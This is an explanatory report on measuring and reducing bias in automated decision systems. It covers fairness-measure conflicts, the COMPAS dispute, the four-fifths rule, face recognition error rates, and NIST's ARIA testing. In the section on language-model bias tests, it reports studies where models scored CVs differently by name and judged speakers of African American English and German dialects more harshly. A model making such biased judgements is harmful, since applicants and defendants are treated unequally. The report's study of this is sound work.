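Calibration lets users compare people from different groups by their scores, but it does not guarantee equal precision. If the selected applicants from A mostly scored 0.9 and those from B mostly scored 0.6, a smaller share of those from B would be qualified, even though each score meant the same thing in both groups.

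The measures also differ in what an employer has to know to calculate them. Selection rates are available as soon as the tool has run, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools relies on the impact ratio. An employer can calculate precision only after seeing how the selected people perform. True and false positive rates also require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, which real employers almost never find out.

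### Why the measures conflict

The employer can defend this tool by citing its equal precision, while a qualified applicant from B can complain about its unequal true positive rates. Both are right about the numbers, and simple algebra shows that a better tool could satisfy them both only in special cases.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* qualified people, of whom the tool selects TPR × *pN*. It also contains (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people, of whom the tool selects FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. Precision fixes the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected. At a precision of 0.80, for instance, there is one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. In general,

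[FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*] = (1 − precision) / precision,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

For group A this comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B to 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.07, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the term *p* / (1 − *p*) can differ, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

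The employer could instead give B the same error rates as A, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. The tool would then select 96 of B's 120 qualified applicants and 56 of the 280 unqualified ones, or 152 in all. B's precision would fall to 0.63, so the recruiter would have some reason to trust a selection from B less. The impact ratio would rise to 0.76. To equalise the selection rates as well, the tool would have to select 200 people from B, and at least 80 of them would be unqualified because B has only 120 qualified applicants.

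Chouldechova (2017) derived this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and concluded that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The one exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person. Its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, so its false negative rates can be equal too.

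Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score means what it appears to mean, so that 70% of the people scored at 0.7 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

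They showed that a scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Equal base rates guarantee only that some method will meet the conditions, and that method may be as useless as giving everyone the same score.

Perfect prediction and exactly equal base rates are both rare. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these two exceptions. For example, suppose precision and the true positive rate are 0.80 in both groups, and A's false positive rate is 0.20. By the identity, B's false positive rate is 0.09 if its base rate is 0.30. If B's base rate is 0.45, its false positive rate is 0.16, and many people might accept the remaining gap of 0.04 between the groups.

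The choice of which measure to give up depends on which mistakes do the most harm and who suffers them. The theorems do not determine that choice, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them to help decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor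 matters. They treated any score above 4 as higher risk.

The counts they published for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Classed as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Classed as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Classed as low risk, among those who did reoffend (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
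| Reoffended, among those classed as higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the error rates. Northpointe answered that precision was about equal for both races, so a higher-risk label meant much the same for either. According to the Crime and Justice Institute (CJI), the outside researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that it was describing how well the test served the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants whom the test had wrongly classed as future criminals.

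Chouldechova showed that the two sides were arguing about measures that could not both be equal across groups. Because the base rates in the data differed, roughly equal precision had to bring unequal error rates. The difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap. By the published counts, if white defendants had had the same precision and true positive rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Moving the cut-off does not help much. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be classed as high risk.

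This does not show that COMPAS is fair. Equal precision was a choice, and the county could instead have equalised error rates by using different cut-offs for each group, though that would have had its own drawbacks. Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance would affect defendants if a court sentenced everyone classed as higher risk to 12 months and everyone else to 2 months. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants, which is the ten-month difference in penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

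A mistake in ProPublica's dataset affects some of these figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied the two-year cut-off and so kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the error rates hardly change. Each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, so it does not depend on how many people are in each group.

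Both sides focused on race, but the same data show that the scores were more clearly miscalibrated by sex. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would have overestimated the risk that women would reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Whether the same person would have fared differently

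All the measures described so far use only the decisions, the outcomes and the groups. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test limited to this information can distinguish some situations that many people would judge differently. For example, two tools can produce identical tables of decisions and outcomes for each group even though one relies on a sound predictor and the other on a stand-in for race.

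Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed looking at causes instead. On their definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, with *X* for the person's recorded attributes, *G* for the group and *Ŷ* for the prediction,

P(*Ŷ*[*G* ← *g*] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ*[*G* ← *g′*] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*).

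The arrow means setting the person's group to a given value and letting the consequences follow. To do this, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what. The analyst first uses the person's record to estimate background traits that it does not contain, such as talent, then changes the group in the model and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction. In the earlier hiring example, women were more likely to have gaps in their employment. If being a woman is a cause of those gaps, changing an applicant's sex in the model changes her chance of a gap, and a tool that marks people down for gaps fails the test.

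Kusner and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges them. Leaving race out of the formula causes the problem. In a simple linear model, adding race lets the insurer subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving, which makes the result counterfactually fair.

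The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to base predictions only on things that the protected characteristic does not influence. This approach also offers a reply to the impossibility results. Group membership may affect the outcome itself, for example when prejudiced employers keep some people out of work and so make them default on loans. In such cases, Kusner and colleagues think the outcome is the wrong thing to predict, and would predict only the part of it that group membership does not cause. That part has the same distribution in every group, so the conflict disappears.

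The causal model is the weak point, because two analysts who disagree about what race influences can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool, and data alone often cannot settle the disagreement. *Counterfactual Fairness* describes the model's equations as a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which alternative worlds count, such as whether an applicant of another race would have had the same parents, school and address.

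*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states another objection in its title. If a prediction uses only factors that group membership does not influence, its distribution will be the same in every group, and so will the selection rates. Anyone who rejects demographic parity because it can exclude a tool that predicts perfectly should therefore have the same doubts about counterfactual fairness. Advocates of counterfactual fairness can answer that a tool that perfectly predicts an outcome shaped by past discrimination is not fair.

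### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

American employers mostly encounter a much simpler measure, the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies set out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.50 is well below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the agencies meant the ratio as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, not as a definition of discrimination. It drew attention because an employer whose test had no adverse impact could skip the technical and expensive work of proving the test valid. Courts have generally declined to adopt the rule. A ratio below four-fifths does not always establish even the first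 step of a disparate impact case, nor does a higher ratio always protect the employer.

Sample size is one reason. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. With five hires, one sex was bound to have at least one more than the other.

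Courts therefore often ask how likely a gap of the observed size would be if only chance were at work. A common test divides the gap by its expected random variation:

*z* = (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)],

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the groups' selection rates, *r* is the overall rate and *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants. A *z* above 1.96 meets the usual 5% cut-off, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap, in one direction or the other, less than one time in 20. The square of *z* is the statistic in the chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test answers the same question by counting the possible ways of dividing the selections, and is safer for small numbers.

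For the hiring tool, *z* is 7.9, so chance is not a believable explanation. For Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, which has a ratio of 0.67 among 200 applicants, *z* is only 1.6, which narrowly misses even a lenient 10% cut-off. They correctly call this disparity clearly more meaningful than the small firm's, but it could still be due to chance.

With very large numbers, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, *z* is 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Some courts therefore want the difference to be large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is significant in both senses, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In its guidance on automated hiring tools, *Title VII and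 AI* (2023), the EEOC repeated that the ratio is no substitute for a significance test.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 99% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, but members of the second group are four times as likely to fail.

Raghavan and Kim warn that further problems arise when developers treat the ratio as a design target. Hardt and colleagues had already noted that an employer can equalize selection rates while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. The hiring tool could reach a ratio of 0.80 if the employer added 60 names drawn at random from the 300 rejected applicants in B. On average, only eight would be qualified, so B's precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.55, and 32 of its qualified applicants would still not get an interview.

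The rule may soon lose its official standing. According to the law firm NT Lakis, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the Guidelines' approach to disparate impact inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the Guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding them would not end the use of significance tests, because courts developed that use in cases brought mostly by civil rights groups and private litigants.

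### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing men with women, and then one ethnic group with another, can miss a disparity that affects only people of a particular sex and ethnicity. Suppose 1,000 applicants divide evenly into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A tool selects 50% of Black men, 50% of white women, 30% of Black women and 30% of white men. The selection rate is then 40% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so the ratio is 1.00 both between the sexes and between the ethnic groups. But the ratio for Black women is 0.60 compared with either Black men or white women.

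One remedy is to check every combination, but the subgroups soon become too small to give reliable results. In a subgroup of ten applicants, a single decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points, and a real disparity may not reach statistical significance. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a tool treated everyone alike and an auditor ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 64%.

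An auditor can reduce both problems by collecting more data. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from other places that use the same procedure in a similar way. This helps only if the tool and the applicants have stayed much the same. Otherwise, the data for a small group support only a wide range of possible ratios, and a ratio of 0.85 for 12 people is almost no evidence of how the tool treats people like them.

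### Guessing race from names and addresses

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. The Guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not done so and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. However, federal data collection may shrink, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the EEO-1 reports, in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Many organisations outside employment, such as lenders, have never recorded race for most of their customers.

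Analysts in the United States often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. It starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with that surname, then adjusts for how common each race is where the person lives:

P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.04% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the percentage of that group living in the neighbourhood gives a Black-to-white ratio of four to one, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has an estimated 80% chance of being Black.

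The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Its accuracy also varies between groups. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, but Black and white Americans share many surnames, so distinguishing between them depends mostly on address. As a result, the formula will tend to classify a Black person in a mostly white suburb as white.

Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make a disparity look smaller, because each group's figures then include some members of the other group. If the method put 20% of each group in the hiring example into the wrong group, the measured selection rates would be 46% for A and 32% for B, and the impact ratio would appear to be 0.69 instead of the true 0.50. With 35% in the wrong group, the ratio would appear to be 0.83, and the tool would seem to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

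Mistakes are often not random, and non-random mistakes can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the method wrongly counts 80 members of B as A because they live in richer, mostly A neighbourhoods, and the tool selected 40 of them. The tool selected only 60 of the remaining 320 members of B, so the apparent ratio falls to 0.38. Many analysts instead split each person between groups, counting someone with an estimated 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This uses more of the information, but it does not remove the error when the people the method misjudges also fare differently from the rest of their group. An auditor can find out how large that error is only by asking a sample of the applicants their race and comparing the answers with the estimates.

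## Why a system can pass its tests and still do harm

A system can do well on the measures in the previous section and still treat people badly if the labels are wrong or the test differs from real use. Testing is the second of the three problem areas in SP 1270, which presents the difficulty as a question of how we know what is right.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to computer systems.

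Schwartz and colleagues describe a hiring system that estimates suitability for a job from time spent in previous jobs, productivity and lost hours. Each of these also reflects things other than suitability. For example, people without reliable transport may have left jobs early. They regard variable names such as "hireability" and "criminality" as a warning sign, because such names imply that the data contain more than they do.

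The previous section assumed that the employer had correctly labelled all 1,000 applicants from groups A and B. Suppose instead that managers wrongly marked 60 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and that the tool selected none of them. The results for B then look like this:

| Group B | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 120 | 180 |
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.45 |
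| True positive rate | 80/120 = 0.67 | 80/180 = 0.44 |
| False positive rate | 20/280 = 0.07 | 20/220 = 0.09 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The tool misses more than half of the qualified people in B, compared with one in five in A. No measure computed from the labels can show this, because the recorded counts would be the same if the managers had been right about those 60 people. Making the tool more accurate against the labels would not solve the problem, because a tool that matched them perfectly would select 120 people from B and still reject the other 60.

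Evidence has to come from outside the labels. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises several of them. Four are easy to apply to the managers' ratings:

- Content validity: the ratings should cover everything relevant to the job. Ratings based only on sales would leave out teamwork.
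- Convergent validity: they should agree with other measurements of the same thing, such as work samples marked without names.
- Predictive validity: they should predict related outcomes that the employer can observe.
- Hypothesis validity: they should fit what is already known. If experience improves performance in this job, more experienced staff should tend to have higher ratings.

The employer could check convergent validity by giving a work trial to 50 people chosen at random from the 260 in B who are unqualified according to both the labels and the tool. If 60 of the 260 are in fact qualified, about 12 of the 50 should do well. The trial takes time and money, and the people who judge it may share the managers' prejudices.

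Reliability is a separate requirement from validity. A reliable measurement gives similar results when repeated. Managers who always underrate the same people produce reliable ratings, so consistency is no evidence that ratings are valid.

### Good results that do not carry over to use

Developers often test a system in more controlled conditions than those in which it will be used. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that experts in the field design the most realistic tests possible. They cite an analysis of hundreds of algorithms for identifying COVID, which found that few were effective.

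A system can also rely on the wrong part of its input. The German public broadcaster BR24 examined a video interview tool that supposedly judged personality from voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. Candidates scored higher when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a feature that happened to accompany the desired answer in its training data. If the test data come from the same source, the shortcut works there too, so the test will not expose it. Comparing scores for men and women may also miss it if both groups have bookshelves behind them at similar rates. Changing one feature at a time, such as the background, is a better check.

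Even a sound test covers only the use that was tested. Several large US cities used an algorithm to help allocate housing to homeless people. Its developers designed it for pre-screening and began to phase it out after some cities used it as a full assessment. The Chicago police withdrew a program that predicted who might become involved in gun violence, citing unintended use and misapplication. In the hiring example, a test of how well the tool chooses people to interview would not justify using its scores to decide whom to dismiss.

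Repeated tuning can produce a good result by luck. Suppose a developer tries 100 models that only guess, independently of one another, on a test of 50 yes-or-no cases. Each has about a 3% chance of getting at least 32 right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 96%. If the developer reports only the best model, it will probably appear at least 64% accurate. The same thing can happen when a developer adjusts a tool until its impact ratio passes 0.80 on one set of applicants. Schwartz and colleagues call this data dredging. Developers usually guard against it by setting some data aside and using them only once, after all tuning is finished.

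For some systems, SP 1270 advises against trying to remove the bias. If a system is technically flawed, rests on pseudoscience or spurious correlations, preys on its users or makes exaggerated claims, the goal should be "to reject the development outright". SP 1270 mentions software that claims to detect criminal tendencies or sexual orientation from a face. Equal error rates across groups would not make such software acceptable, because it has no scientific basis for judging anyone. In the United States, selling it may also break laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

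### Averages that hide subgroups

The screening rule that misjudged 10% of 900 men and 30% of 100 women was right 88% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how much less accurate it was for women. Disaggregated testing reveals such differences by reporting results separately for each group. SP 1270 calls this "stratified performance evaluation" and treats it as a basic step.

The study that made the practice well known was Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology,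 and found these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Reporting results separately by sex and by skin colour would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

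The companies responded, and when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The original figures are therefore out of date, and they never measured face recognition, which is the separate task of deciding whether two photos show the same person.

### Face recognition today

Face recognition can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photos of different people. Some systems make one-to-one comparisons, such as between a traveller's face and their passport photo. Others search a whole database, called a gallery.

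In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photos and reported that most of them performed differently for different demographic groups. It now publishes results continuously. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which NIST updated on December 22, 2025, describes the current test of searches. NIST runs 858,098 good-quality photos against a gallery of 727,975 photos taken at border crossings. It groups people by sex and four regions of birth, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. For each algorithm, it sets the match threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery produce a false positive.

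At that threshold, the gap in false positive rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. NIST's examples include a rate for East Asian women about 200 times that for East European women, which would mean a false match in roughly 40% of searches, and a rate for West African women about 19 times that for East European women. In other NIST results, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation given in June, shows an algorithm with a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

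The gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances to match a lookalike. That explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference. The rest comes from how well the algorithm distinguishes people within each group.

Tiny error rates in single comparisons become large ones in a search. If an algorithm compares a photo with everyone in the gallery, and false matches occur only within the same group, then

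false positive rate of a search ≈ number of people from that group in the gallery × false match rate per comparison.

In an invented example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. Multiplying the number of people by the false match rate gives the expected number of false matches per search, which is 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 for women and 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 for men. Women make up a fifth of the gallery, but a search for a woman who is not in it is more than 20 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a man who is not in it. This formula does not apply to every product, since some algorithms search in other ways and keep false positive rates more stable.

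False positive rates also vary with age. In one-to-one comparisons, the algorithm innovatrics_011 wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. NIST generally finds more false positives for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

Differences in false negatives are much smaller than those in false positives, and often arise from how the photo is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* mentions underexposed photos of people with dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. Critics have objected that NIST's photos are too good to represent real conditions. NIST concedes that it lacks photos with every possible defect, but says the large differences in false positives appear even in good photos. How poor photos affect those differences is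 still unclear.

The best algorithms are now extremely accurate at finding people who are in the gallery. According to Grother, a recent leading algorithm will find the person every time if the gallery photo is not too old and the images have few quality problems, with exceptions such as identical twins. This accuracy does little to protect people who are not in the gallery, because they are the ones at risk of a false match. In many police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photo is not in the gallery, all the candidates are wrong, and a human reviewer has to rule them out.

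The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. A good average benchmark score would not have revealed how the system performed in those stores.

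### Why free-form output is harder to test

A chatbot's answers can't be tallied as selections and rejections the way a hiring tool's decisions can. In 2022 Schwartz and colleagues described measuring the fairness of free-form text, audio and video as a challenge with serious social consequences. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) divides the work into defining what unfairness means in the setting, devising a way to label and score the output, and applying that method to a set of prompts.

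An employer might ask a language model to write references for a man and a woman with the same record. The letters may differ in length, or one may emphasize diligence and the other leadership, and someone has to decide which differences matter. The letters may also change when the user rewords the request, so one pair is weak evidence of whether the model is biased.

Human graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model to do the grading. The validity of that model then needs checking as well as the validity of the test. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers used a model to compare ChatGPT's answers to users with different names. The model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones. The paper reported harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to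 about 1% for older models on some tasks.

### What bias tests of language models have found

Many researchers avoid the grading problem by asking a model for a score or a decision. In a name-swap audit, they submit the same CV under names that suggest different sexes or races. Because they assign the names at random, a difference in average results must come from the names.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. They generally gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

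Asking a model to choose between candidates can make a small preference look larger. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and swapped the names so that each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated CVs one at a time, the difference between women and men was negligible. The models also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt, a bias unrelated to sex that would still be unfair to applicants.

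In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether audits with simple prompts predict how models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, behave with more realistic ones. When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for equally qualified applicants from different groups differed by up to 12 percentage points, although earlier work had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. With a 12-point gap, 500 applicants from one group would get 60 more interviews than 500 from another.

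The differences favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. This agrees with An and colleagues about women but conflicts with their result for Black men. The two studies used different models, prompts and jobs, so both results could be right. Together they show that an employer cannot infer the direction of a model's bias from the direction of past discrimination, or rely on an audit of a different model. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and an employer using one would have to test it.

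Name-swap audits compare CVs that differ only in the name, so they also cannot detect a rule that disadvantages a group because of what its members' CVs usually contain. The hiring tool that marked down applicants with employment gaps, most of whom were women, would pass such an audit because changing the name leaves the gap in place.

Dialect, like a name, can signal someone's race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial, they convicted those speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the models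 gave much more positive descriptions. A test that names the group could therefore miss the bias.

German dialects produced a different pattern. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects with the same sentences in standard German. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this bias affected their decisions. Openly labelling someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did, so testers need to try both.

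Short tests may reveal little about longer writing. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) used seven models to compare three standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Choosing the model that looked least biased in the standard tests was no better than picking at random for finding the least biased one in the realistic tasks. The study covers one kind of stereotype and few models, but the short tests were supposed to predict this kind of behaviour, so they lacked predictive validity, the term used earlier.

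### Testing with people: NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is meant to bring tests closer to real use. It evaluates whole applications at three levels. In model testing, NIST gives the application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task, chatting for as long as they like, and then fill in a questionnaire.

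In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (November 2025), Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's dietary needs, and give accurate travel advice. An application broke the rules if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information.

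NIST (2025) combined the judgements of expert annotators with the testers' own impressions into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

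NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. But the levels of testing gave different results for the same application. With only the fixed prompts, A would have seemed almost free of problems, and C much worse than it seemed to people using it normally. Experts and users also disagreed. In the field tests of B, the annotators' judgements gave a risk score of 3.58 and the users' impressions gave 5.00.

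Annotation was difficult even for these simple tasks. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. In their initial judgements of whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Deciding whether a conversation was subtly unfair to someone would probably be harder.

The pilot tested for bias only indirectly. NIST used meal planning as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and red teamers tried to get recipes containing ingredients that the user had ruled out. Ignoring a nut allergy is a serious failure, but a different one from giving one social group worse service than another. To detect unequal service, testers would need to compare results between groups, with enough people in each to distinguish a real gap from chance.

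The programme is still active, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on September 18, 2026. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that the programme was meant to work across sectors. Officials hope to apply it to government services, critical infrastructure and commercial products. NIST is also working on ways to show how uncertain the scores are, which a buyer would need to know before treating a difference between 2.36 and 2.88 as real.

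## Technical methods for reducing bias and their limits

When a test shows that a system treats groups differently, engineers can try to change the system. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on how to do this and sorts the methods by when they intervene. Some change the data before training, some change what the model optimises during training, and others change how its output becomes a decision afterwards. Most of these methods need data on who belongs to which group, and EU law lets developers process such data only under certain conditions.

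The examples below again use the hiring tool that selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 100 of 400 from group B. It selected 80% of the qualified applicants in A and 67% of those in B, and made 180 mistakes overall.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting starts with labelled records and attaches a weight to each, which sets how much a mistake on that record counts during training. The weight is

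*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose the employer trains a new version of the tool on the 1,000 applicants, 420 of whom are qualified. A qualified person in B then gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.42 / 0.12 = 1.40.

| | Number of people | Weight | Weighted number |
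|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 300 | 0.84 | 252 |
| A, unqualified | 300 | 1.16 | 348 |
| B, qualified | 120 | 1.40 | 168 |
| B, unqualified | 280 | 0.83 | 232 |

The weighted base rate is 0.42 in both groups (252/600 in A and 168/400 in B). Belonging to B no longer predicts being unqualified, so a feature that is only a proxy for the group does not help the model predict who is qualified.

Reweighting does not guarantee equal selection rates. If some feature identified qualified people perfectly, the model would learn to use it with or without the weights, and would still select 50% of A and 30% of B. Reweighting also does not correct wrong labels.

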